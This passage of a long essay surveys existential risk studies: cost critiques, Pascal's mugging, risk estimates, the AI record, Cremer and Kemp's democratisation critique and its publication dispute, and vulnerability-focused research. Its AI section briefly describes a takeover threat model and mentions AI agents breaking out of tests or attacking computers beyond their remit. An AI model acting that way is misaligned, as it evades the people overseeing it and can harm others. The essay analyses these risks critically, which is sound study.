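Thorstad applies the point to a cost estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that governments could spend $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. Under their most favourable model, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. They left out all other causes of human extinction. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Under their least favourable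 model, it rises to at least $12,500.

If existential risk stays high, saving humanity from one threat gains little, because another will probably destroy it before long. A high estimate of the risk can therefore weaken the case for making the subject a priority, although people usually treat it as a reason to do so.

Defenders can avoid this problem if they believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Ord holds this view, and Bostrom gives some reasons for it. A disaster on one planet could not destroy humanity if it had self-sustaining settlements on many. A civilisation that had already developed most of the possible technologies would have fewer dangerous ones left to discover, and it might also be much better at foreseeing dangers.

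This forecast about technology and politics in the distant future is not absurd, but people who agree that future lives matter can reasonably doubt it. Without it, reducing existential risk may still be one of the best uses of money, but it is no longer obviously better than everything else by many orders of magnitude.

### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that tiny probabilities shouldn't be multiplied by huge values at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it with a story in 2007, which Bostrom retold two years later. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. If you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth, and he offers 10³⁰ years of happy life, then handing over your wallet has an expected value of ten billion happy years. By this reasoning you should hand it over, and if you hesitate, he can raise the offer.

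Assigning a probability of zero would settle the matter, but Bayesian reasoners cannot do that, because no evidence could then change their minds. The comparison with existential risk is uncomfortable because Bostrom, in his famous sentence, also multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number and tells people to act on the product.

The simplest reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit. Thorstad lists the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith among those who resist letting very unlikely outcomes dictate decisions. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. A post on Anders Sandberg's blog, *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, considers ignoring any risk of destroying the world that is below one in ten billion, since such a risk kills less than one person in expectation. The same standard would let a lone chemist run any experiment that was not certain to kill her.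 If future lives count as well, and 10⁴⁶ of them are at stake, the limit falls almost to zero, at one in 10⁴⁶.

Robin Hanson suggested a different answer. Few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so the more lives the mugger claims to control, the less you should believe that they depend on you. This works against the mugger, but it may also work against longtermists, who believe that they live at a rare moment when a few people can affect the fate of nearly everyone who will ever exist. They can reply that they have evidence for this, such as the existence of nuclear weapons, while the mugger has none.

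The strongest reply is that the real probabilities are not tiny. If the risk this century is near one in six, and a serious international effort could lower it by one percentage point, then the argument is not a case of Pascal's mugging. One person's contribution might still change the odds very little, but the same is true of one person's vote. This defence works well for the field as a whole, but it does not support the claim about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which defenders would do better to drop. Bostrom himself says in a footnote to the 2013 paper that moral theories of this kind have unresolved problems with extremely small chances and infinite values.

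Beard and Torres note that if a theory implies people should let a billion others die for an imperceptible change in risk, one can reject the theory rather than accept that implication. This objection has less force the more the case for existential risk research relies on large and measurable reductions in risk.

### Studying one cause at a time

The founders mostly looked for such reductions with the etiological approach. A researcher puts a probability on each link between a cause and extinction, then multiplies them. If a nuclear war has a 10% chance, a severe nuclear winter follows in half of such wars, and one such winter in a hundred ends in extinction, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in two thousand. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

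A chain like this shows where to intervene as well as how worried to be. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total, so better grain storage could do as much good as fewer warheads. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three stages of defence apply the same idea to all kinds of extinction risk. However, the multiplication covers only the routes the researcher has thought of, so some researchers would rather start from the weaknesses of societies.

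Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct follows the method. He ranked them roughly from most to least probable, beginning with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim. The list also includes "something unforeseen".

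A risk calculation can be wrong as well as incomplete. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses a point that Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had made about very small risks. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their analysis is badly flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, which is a hundred times the risk they calculated.

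For many of the worst threats there is no calculation to correct, so researchers have to rely on judgement. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the end of the century, though Bostrom warns that the participants may not represent experts in general. The best-known estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*, where he put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. His figures for separate causes included one in ten for AI with goals at odds with human values, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in a million for asteroids and comets. He said each could easily be three times too high or too low. These figures are the judgements of one careful and influential researcher in 2020 rather than measurements.

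Because effective altruists also weigh how neglected and tractable a problem is, they may put a smaller risk ahead of a larger one. If ten thousand experts already study one danger and ten study another that is a fifth as likely, an eleventh person may well do more good by studying the second. Bostrom gave an example of neglect in 2012, when he counted academic papers and found far more on dung beetles than on human extinction.

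### The case for a narrow field

The best reason for specialising is that other researchers neglect some of the worst threats. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom feared that any new money for existential risk would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Machine superintelligence, totalitarianism and future synthetic biology would lose out because researchers must leave their usual subjects to work on them. He also thought money could drift towards global catastrophes that humanity would survive. On this view, a field of a few dozen people will add little if it takes up every serious problem in the world. It will do more with a shared definition and a short list of the worst threats that others neglect.

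The shared definition is useful here because it helps people decide what to leave out. In 2002 Bostrom excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, on the grounds that it would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who want to prevent mass death will find that exclusion terrible, but it may seem sensible to someone who thinks that thousands of people already work on South Asian security and almost nobody works on machine superintelligence.

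Defenders add that existential risks do not allow trial and error, because nobody can learn from extinction the way safety engineers learn from accidents. A few people therefore have to work on dangers for which there are no data yet, even if their colleagues find it embarrassing. But Bostrom also warned that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties.

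Specialising also risks choosing the wrong speciality. A small group that agrees early on what matters most has few people to tell it that it is mistaken. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom himself suggested that the most cost-effective step might be to fund analysis of "a wide range" of existential risks, which fits poorly with a very short list. The case for a narrow field is therefore strongest when its members can show that they chose the right speciality.

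### The record on AI

AI is the best evidence that defenders of the founders' approach have. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people might give a superintelligent machine the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky had also begun to worry about this by then. Very few academics took the risk seriously at the time, and most of the companies that now lead AI development did not exist.

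Two decades later the concern had become respectable. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2025 the first International AI Safety Report, commissioned by governments and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discussed loss of control over AI at length. If the field had waited for an established discipline to raise the problem, it would have started much later.

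This is a success, but a fair test has to cover the whole list of risks. In 2002 Bostrom ranked AI below self-replicating nanorobots and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and neither has become a practical concern since. Defenders can argue that a field looking for neglected dangers should expect many misses, and that one early warning about something important makes up for them. That is reasonable, but it is a reason to credit the founders for raising the question, not for estimating probabilities well.

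People can also agree that the danger deserves attention without agreeing on its size. The 2025 report recorded opinions on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely. For AI to cause extinction, a system has to pursue goals its makers did not intend, gain enough power to do enormous harm and defeat the people who try to stop it, and the result has to be fatal for everyone. When an AI agent breaks out of a test or attacks computers it should have left alone, the incident is strong evidence for the first of these conditions and some evidence that safeguards fail in practice. It is much weaker evidence for the rest, especially if people notice the attack and shut the agent down.

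Suppose someone puts the chance of the first step at 50% and the chance that all the others would then follow at 20%, for a total of 10%. If incidents convinced her that the first step was certain, her total would rise to 20%. She would have good reason to worry more, but the 20% would still rest on her judgement about events nobody has seen.

Critics also reply that the community helped to build the advanced AI it warned about. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, was an early investor in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Several of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism. If these people and their money made advanced AI arrive sooner, the founders helped create some of the danger.

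Those involved usually answer that others would have built the technology anyway, and that it is better to have worried people in the leading companies than unworried ones. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without their involvement. A community can also easily get this kind of judgement wrong when the same people supply the warnings, the money and some of the companies.

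## Criticism from inside: the call to democratise the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers, argued that the outlook on which their own field was built was too unusual, too crude in its methods and too dangerous to rely on. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) accepts that people should study human extinction, but questions who gets to define the catastrophe and who decides which risks everyone should run to avoid it.

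The paper first appeared as a preprint. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a chapter in an anthology edited by researchers at the Cambridge centre, repeats most of the paper's opening almost word for word. Cremer and Kemp add a blunter summary, in which they write that the field itself poses a high level of "response risk", the risk that a remedy does more harm than good.

### The techno-utopian approach

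The "techno-utopian approach", as Cremer and Kemp define it, has three pillars: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Someone who accepts all three will think that a future with the most advanced technology possible could hold enormous value, that losing it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent that loss. Cremer and Kemp add that this duty can extend to exceptional measures.

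They call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real texts fit more or less closely, and don't claim that everyone in the field believes all of it. They compare it with "capitalism", a word that is useful even though capitalist countries differ. They point to the field's best-known books and most cited papers to show that the approach dominates. In May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had a combined 1,046 citations on Google Scholar, while a 2018 paper with a rival framework had 24.

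The gap is so wide partly because the rival paper was much newer. Citations also show which definitions people use rather than what they believe. A researcher writing about volcanic ash can quote Bostrom's definition without sharing his views.

Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where many readers rejected the label. In her post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), she recalled that some reviewers had already told her that the approach did not exist or, if it did, was not dominant. One commenter agreed with most of the paper's core claims but thought most modern work on longtermism does not rely on the three pillars, even if most of its authors hold some version of them. Another argued that people with much more modest hopes for the future would often choose the same priorities.

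Cremer replied that longtermism need not be techno-utopian, and that she and Kemp were longtermists of another kind. But she said that in practice most longtermists do work within the techno-utopian approach, citing their visions of the future and their attachment to technological and economic growth. The label is accurate for Bostrom's early papers and fairly accurate for the books that made the field famous. Cremer and Kemp did not survey researchers, so it is unknown whether the label described most of them in 2021.

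### Definitions that carry a minority's values

Bostrom is at least open about the values behind his 2013 definition. He measures success by "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and counts any permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore count as one, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

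Cremer and Kemp write that counting both extinction and a future of a billion good years as existential catastrophes treats the two as morally equivalent. Their claim is too strong, since even a strict total utilitarian would much prefer a billion good years to none. But the definition of existential catastrophe determines what the field works on, and very few people would include both futures in it.

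Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he doesn't specify what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first reduce the risks to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. Ord already counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, so he has answered part of the question before the discussion begins.

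Ord's defenders can answer that there are some futures almost everyone would want to avoid, and that an asteroid strike removes good options on any theory of value. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but think agreement doesn't extend much further. Their example is weak. They write that people who value virtue, freedom or equality may have no reason to abhor a future without industry, and a commenter replied that before industry, nearly half of all children died. Less extreme cases pose a more serious difficulty for Ord. People who agree about asteroids and child mortality could still disagree about whether a permanent ban on human enhancement would ruin humanity's prospects.

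The definitions are also vague. None specifies how much potential must be lost, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable the event must be before it counts. Two careful researchers could apply the same definition, produce different lists of risks and have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four parts:

- **Extinction ethics** asks whether and why human extinction would be bad.
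- **Existential ethics** compares different kinds of society and different futures.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** looks for what could cause global disasters and how likely they are.
- **The study of extinction risks** looks for what makes extinction more or less likely, including those disasters.

With this division, a volcanologist could estimate the chance of a worldwide famine without having an opinion on posthumans. Journalists might also stop reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction alone, since it includes permanent collapse and dystopia. A drawback is that the two empirical parts leave out an endless tyranny that kills few people. Researchers would still need values to decide what to study first. Cremer and Kemp concede that some questions, such as whether a protective measure is proportionate to the danger, will need both ethics and risk analysis.

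### Weak tools and uncertain numbers

Researchers in the field often ask whether a hazard is "existential", and give it less attention if they decide it isn't. Some writers on climate change, for example, add up its predicted harms and ask whether the total would kill everyone, although hazards also interact with one another and with weaknesses in society. Cremer and Kemp think researchers should instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction in the world as it is.

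They also argue that the yes-or-no question favours speculation. Climate scientists have data that limit how extreme their scenarios can be, whereas someone writing about a machine that nobody has built can describe a complete path to human extinction. A commenter replied that "speculative" describes our knowledge of a danger, not the danger itself, which could still kill us. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk, but thinner evidence is no reason to rank AI above other dangers.

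Expected-value calculations have a similar problem, because people in the field rely on them most where they know the probabilities least. A figure such as one in six makes a personal judgement look like a measurement. Cremer and Kemp could have made this point more strongly if they had checked Bostrom's most famous sum. They quote it without noticing that it is wrong, and also misstate his 10⁵⁴ years of life as 10⁵⁴ people.

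Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold, below which the field would not spend its resources. One commenter objected that a threshold on probabilities could also rule out voting, since a single vote in most American states has less than one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election. He added that supporters of the founding outlook, including Bostrom, had been the first to point out many of the problems with expected value. Cremer and Kemp admit that they know of no consistent solution. Their warning about false precision is sound, but it offers no way to choose between two poorly understood dangers.

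Cremer and Kemp also criticise the belief that nobody can stop technological progress. Researchers who hold it usually recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why this should be easier than a ban. They cite weather warfare, where research seems to have declined after a 1976 treaty banned the practice. But a commenter who checked their source found that it also described serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may have had little to do with the decline.

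### Exceptional measures

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that fear of extinction can justify almost anything. They call governments' tendency to seize emergency powers in response to a threat the "Stomp Reflex", and note that such powers often outlast the emergency. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons. The country adopted the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance and detention, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster.

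Their main example from within the field is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagined that some future invention might let small groups, or even individuals, destroy civilisation. If so, he argued, preventing such destruction could require constant surveillance of everyone. He described a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that each person would have to wear, while "freedom officers" watched for trouble and could send in the police.

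Readers on the forum called this account unfair. Bostrom did not say the hypothesis was true, and he discussed how such a system could help despots or impose one ideology on everybody. Cremer replied that Bostrom's intentions mattered less than how readers would take the idea. He had published it in a policy journal with a box listing policy implications, promoted it in a TED talk, and ended a magazine article by addressing people in a position to influence policing or global governance.

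Cremer and Kemp write in their main text that Bostrom "argues for the need" for such surveillance, and they leave the more cautious reading to a footnote. This misstates his argument, which is conditional. But their criticism is partly fair, because an author who writes for policymakers should expect some of them to remember the proposal without its condition.

### Do unusual values make the research unsafe?

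Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that relying on it alone is risky. They have reasonable evidence that the values are unusual, at least among those surveyed. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified as consequentialists, a group that includes all utilitarians and many others. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Nobody knew how many people in the wider population accepted transhumanist ideas.

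The unusual values are dangerous only if they change what researchers recommend, powerful people act on the advice, and the result is worse than what a more representative group would have produced.

For the first step, Cremer and Kemp observe that scholars in the field readily support bans on dangerous biological experiments but rarely support bans on AI. They suspect this is because AI, unlike the experiments, is central to the future these scholars hope for. That suspicion was fair in 2021, but it is much less convincing now that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite its transhumanist origins, calls for a halt to AI development.

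The founders' values never required haste, as Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed shows. Cremer and Kemp describe a trap in which humanity must either build dangerous technologies or suffer the "catastrophe" of stagnation, but the trap exists only if the halt to development is permanent. Ord's warning, which they quote, is about people who "completely renounce further technological progress", so a transhumanist can accept it and still support a long pause.

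The critics have better evidence that people in power listen to the field. The UN Secretary-General used the term "existential risks" in a major report, Boris Johnson referred to Ord as British prime minister, and a think tank passed the field's advice to the British government. None of this shows that a government adopted a harmful policy because of the field.

The last step is the weakest. The governments in Cremer and Kemp's historical examples did not take emergency powers for the sake of posthumans, and democracy did not reliably restrain them. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and a commenter pointed out that Covid lockdowns, among the most illiberal policies in history, were often extremely popular. Another commenter, John Halstead, argued that any view with an enormous moral priority could lead to the same abuse. Someone concerned about the billions of animals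 in factory farms could also conclude that people's rights hardly matter by comparison.

The danger therefore comes mainly from great fear combined with weak checks, whether or not the people who are afraid have unusual values. A narrower version of Cremer and Kemp's claim still holds. People who share assumptions have trouble finding the mistakes in them, and people who give great weight to the distant future may accept sacrifices that those asked to make them would refuse. These are good reasons to have outsiders check the field's recommendations, whatever its researchers believe.

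### Who would decide, and how

Cremer and Kemp take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, for whom it means that a large and varied group of people discuss a question with equal power and then combine their preferences, for instance by majority vote. They propose surveys, a more diverse field, and assemblies in which citizens from around the world deliberate about the futures they want. Policy recommendations would go through an assembly and then need the approval of a wider group of ordinary citizens.

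Suppose researchers recommended spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Under this scheme, they would first publish their estimates and assumptions, including what would happen if a war stopped the spraying and the planet warmed rapidly. A randomly selected assembly would then question experts who disagreed with one another. The assembly, instead of the experts, would then decide by vote whether the risk was acceptable.

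Cremer and Kemp also expect democratic groups to make fewer mistakes. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. However, everyone in that model has the same goal and differs only in how they search for solutions. The model therefore supports bringing more methods and disciplines into the field, but provides little evidence on whether it needs a wider range of values.

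Some of their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that democracies make war less likely, but a commenter noted that the research they cite is about wars between democracies. He pointed to a review in which most studies found little or no link between democracy and a country's tendency to go to war in general.

Several commenters asked whether the argument proved too much. They pointed out that the experts who write the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports are hardly a random sample of humanity, and that majorities once held terrible views about women, slavery and animals. They asked whether Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet until most people agreed with them. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had never proposed to replace experts with citizens, and that several countries already run assemblies on climate change without abolishing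 their scientists. She thereby answered the point about expertise, but did not say what reformers should do when an assembly is wrong.

Future people are harder to represent in an assembly because they can't attend. One reader complained that the paper did not mention this, and a longtermist may think that an assembly of living people is itself an unrepresentative elite. Organisers could appoint some members to speak for later generations, but someone alive today would have to choose them and decide how many votes they get.

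Even a commenter who defended the paper at length thought that democratic control would work badly for grants. Donors who back unlikely projects in the hope of a few great successes will often choose things that a majority would reject, and a cause is neglected because most people pay it little attention. Cremer and Kemp's procedure is therefore much better suited to policies that would affect everybody than to choosing research topics.

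### Would everyone gain if the minority specialised?

One forum reader went further and argued that the field *should* be unrepresentative. Longtermists care far more than most people about preventing extinction, while people with other values care more about schools, hospitals or the arts. If each group has extra influence over what it cares about most, each may do better by its own standards than if all groups had equal influence over everything. Longtermists would have an outsized say in one small field while giving up little that matters to them elsewhere.

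The argument is similar to the case for trade between countries, and if it is right, a supposed defect is an advantage. The argument also fits the history of the subject. Universities could have set up institutes to compare all the threats to human survival well before 2005, but most of the people who wanted to do so had unusual values.

Another reader replied that such specialisation becomes harder to defend as its effects on other people grow. If longtermists promoted worldwide surveillance, everybody would live with the consequences, including people who had never agreed to it. The first reader mostly agreed, but doubted that longtermists could dominate such a decision, since many other interests also shape democratic lawmaking. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this doubt in their paper, which describes the field's scholars as "rapidly and intentionally growing in influence".

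Specialisation is a convincing reason to let a minority choose its own research. It is a less convincing defence of definitions and risk estimates that governments adopt, because officials may not know which values went into them.

### The dispute over publication

Cremer's forum post drew as much attention as the paper. She wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to disagree.

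According to Cremer, some people, often senior scholars in the field, tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared that criticising central figures would cost them grants from effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some reviewers accused Cremer and her co-author of poor scholarship or bad intentions, while other effective altruists engaged generously and improved the paper. Many thanked the two in private, and some who agreed with them asked not to be named.

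This account is Cremer's own testimony. She did not name the people who had put pressure on her, citing their privacy, so outsiders cannot check what they said or did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's first director, confirmed on the forum that he had seen an earlier draft. Cremer said that he had called it polemical and made conflicting recommendations. That is ordinary criticism of a draft and not evidence that he tried to stop publication.

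The funders denied that they would punish critics. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to consider funding serious criticism of the movement's ideas. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted it would be displeased did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, also offered to fund critiques.

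Aaron Gertler, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was about to join Open Philanthropy, said he had often looked for proof of retaliation and never found any. He noted that Open Philanthropy had funded Cremer's institute steadily. He found no sign that it had funded Kemp's centre after 2015, so it had no grant there to withdraw.

Cremer largely agreed. She wrote that she had not seen enough evidence to justify the senior scholars' fears, and that her own experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs had believed the danger was real and acted on it. If she is right, fear of a funder can suppress criticism even when the funder is tolerant. A public promise is also limited evidence of how a grantmaker will treat an application in private.

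Other readers recognised the problem, but one case in the discussion shows that it can be hard to interpret. Michael Plant, who studies happiness, said that he had asked the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year since 2015 to take measures of well-being seriously, and had felt dismissed. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had investigated the topic in 2015, found serious weaknesses in the evidence and moved on. The researcher had published some interview notes but no report, so Plant could hardly tell whether his idea had been considered and rejected or just ignored.

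Émile Torres, by then a fierce opponent of longtermism, later complicated Cremer's story by saying publicly that they had been a co-author of an earlier version of the paper. Some readers accused Cremer and Kemp of hiding this. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, which she saw in December 2020, and that the three had parted over tone and content and because Torres had already published large parts of it. She admitted that Torres's reputation among effective altruists was also a factor. She added that the people who opposed publication had seen a completely different paper and had not raised Torres's involvement. The disclosure is relevant to how open Cremer and Kemp were about the paper's origins, but it does not settle whether anyone pressed them to withdraw it.

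### What became of the reforms

Cremer ended her post with a list of changes she wanted effective altruism to make. She wanted to break up the big funding bodies and make organisations less dependent on technology billionaires. She also called for protection for whistle-blowers, funding for critical work, bottom-up control over grants, and transparency about decisions on funding and those made at the private forum where the movement's leaders met. She thought researchers should come from more academic fields and meet academic standards, and that the movement should stop glorifying individual thinkers and treating so much information as too dangerous to share.

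Sympathetic readers asked how this would work. Most large funders are private foundations, and one commenter pointed out that only the foundations themselves could break them up. Their donors would have to give money to people who did not share their aims. Others defended the principle, arguing that someone who has offended somebody is less likely to be rejected by every funder if there are several, even if they have similar values. But each funder would still have to distinguish bad work from work it merely disliked.

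The collapse of FTX in November 2022 strengthened the case for spreading out the field's funding. Earlier that year, the FTX Future Fund, backed by the company's billionaire founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given many outside people their own budgets for making grants. But the money still came from one source, and the scheme ended when the company collapsed.

Two months later an anonymous group of effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a very long post that took up many of Cremer's themes. They wanted to split up the large funders and to make funding decisions collectively within a few years, starting with small experiments. Their anonymity shows that they feared the consequences of speaking out, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified. A widely read reply argued that the money belongs to the donors, not the community. A separate statement in 2023 called for pluralism in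 existential risk studies itself.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Break up the large funders | Not adopted. Open Philanthropy stayed in one piece, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and sought more outside donors |
| Pay for criticism | Adopted for a time. A contest in 2022 awarded about $120,000 for critical essays |
| Control grants from below | Tried on a small scale. Forum users voted on how to divide funds of tens of thousands of dollars |
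| Protect whistle-blowers | Studied. A small group published advice in 2023 and 2024 but had no power over organisations |
| Open up leaders' meetings | Partly in place already. Organisers had published survey results from the 2019 meeting two years before Cremer's post |

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, also moved in the reformers' direction when it announced in late 2023 that it would make its projects independent and close down. It did so after the FTX collapse had brought it legal trouble, so the change can hardly be credited to Cremer's argument. Nobody has shown that her post caused the other changes either, although the contest came only months after MacAskill's offer.

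Funders and organisers mostly adopted the reforms that did not change who controlled the money. They could pay for a critical essay, or let forum users divide a small fund, and still decide every large grant themselves.

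## The case for studying vulnerable systems as well as hazards

Some critics think that citizens' assemblies and a wider choice of funders would not fix the field's main fault, which is its method. A more varied group of researchers could still study one hazard at a time and ask whether it might kill everybody. These critics want the field to study the societies that a hazard strikes as closely as the hazard itself, because the weaknesses of those societies often determine how many people die.

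Researchers who study ordinary disasters have long considered vulnerability as well as hazards. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. Differences in vulnerability and exposure help explain why the stronger earthquake killed far fewer people. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society liable to serious harm when a hazard strikes. Haiti was more vulnerable because most of its buildings followed no building code, while Chile enforced a strict one. Exposure refers to the points where a hazard and a vulnerable society meet. Haiti's exposure was high because the earthquake happened very close to its crowded capital.

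The critics also draw on the study of systemic risk, a term best known from banking. In 2007 and 2008, losses on American home loans, though small compared with the world's total wealth, brought down banks that depended on one another and led to a worldwide recession. According to *Global systemic risk*, a statement by the Cambridge centre CSER, specialists in global catastrophe have made few connections with this research, while specialists in systemic risk rarely consider the worst cases. Several groups have tried to bring the two fields together since 2014.

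### Damage to nature and damage to people

In an early attempt from environmental science, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine "planetary boundaries" in 2009, including limits on greenhouse gases, the loss of species and the use of fresh water. They feared that the Earth might shift into a very different state beyond some threshold. Since nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, they placed each boundary at a safe distance.

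Seth Baum and the Japanese researcher Itsuki Handoh decided to combine the idea of planetary boundaries with global catastrophic risk while Baum was visiting Kyoto in 2012, as Baum recalls in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2014). Their paper, *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014), replaced the fixed safety margin with a probability of crossing each threshold. It also added a separate boundary for human society, because the original boundaries measured only the state of nature.

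Baum and Handoh use phosphorus as their example. Farmers use it as fertiliser, and what washes off the fields feeds algae, whose decay uses up the oxygen in lakes and coastal waters. They conclude that disrupting the phosphorus cycle could do great harm to nature but might not be a catastrophe for humanity.

This distinction is useful because people easily mistake one kind of damage for the other. In 2025 scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that humanity had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. That is alarming, but the count does not measure how close humanity is to disaster. Baum and Handoh's framework does not answer whether crossing an environmental boundary would push society over its own, which they call an important research question.

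The UN's disaster office, UNDRR, later used the same pair of ideas in *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*. The paper describes four scenarios, based on whether catastrophic risk is high or low and whether people have crossed the planetary boundaries. Only the "Stable Earth" scenario does no harm to the world's development goals. That finding is unsurprising, but the paper put the field's concerns before officials who normally plan for floods and earthquakes.

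### Where different disasters meet

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and four colleagues at the Cambridge centre examined how damage from catastrophes reaches people. For each scenario, they asked which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight, and food production fails. People do not prevent this because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

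A comparison of eight scenarios found that an asteroid impact, a volcanic supereruption and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. Specialists in these three subjects have little else in common. But research on producing food without sunlight could save lives after any of these disasters, so it may deserve more money than an expert on any one of them would give it.

The human failures are harder to classify, because the same disaster can have very different origins. A pandemic might start because a government spent too little on checking farm animals for disease, or because a laboratory let a virus escape. These failures need different remedies, even if the two outbreaks then spread in the same way. Avin and colleagues also discuss the accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting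 it. A geologist could have estimated the chance of the tsunami, but noticing that conflict of interest would have required an understanding of regulation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared weakness can matter. Suppose that, over some period, a supereruption has a 1% chance of happening and a nuclear war has a 10% chance. Either one would have a 40% chance of causing worldwide food failure, and relief efforts would then have a 50% chance of failing. The eruption contributes 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2%, and the war contributes 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2.0%. The total risk of a worldwide famine without relief is therefore about 2.2%.

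Nobody knows how to prevent supereruptions, and preventing all of them would reduce the total only to 2.0%. Halving the chance that relief fails would reduce the total to 1.1%, because better relief helps after either disaster.

Improving food relief helps much less if the two hazards do not share a pathway. Suppose that nuclear war still contributes 2.0 percentage points of the total but kills mainly by destroying power stations, ports and hospitals. Food relief then helps only after an eruption, and halving its chance of failure lowers the total from 2.2% to 2.1%, one-eleventh of the earlier reduction.

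| Measure (all numbers invented) | Risk left if both disasters work through food failure | Risk left if only the eruption does |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Prevent every supereruption | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Halve the chance of nuclear war | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Halve the chance that food relief fails | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The table also supports working on hazards. Halving the chance of nuclear war reduces the risk almost as much as halving the chance that relief fails, because war accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk. It also works whether or not the pathways are shared. A shared weakness matters most when several hazards of similar size depend on it, and much less when one hazard is much larger than the others. Avin and colleagues add that a policy does not deserve priority merely because it is relevant to several risks, since its cost and effectiveness matter too.

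### A test on the food trade

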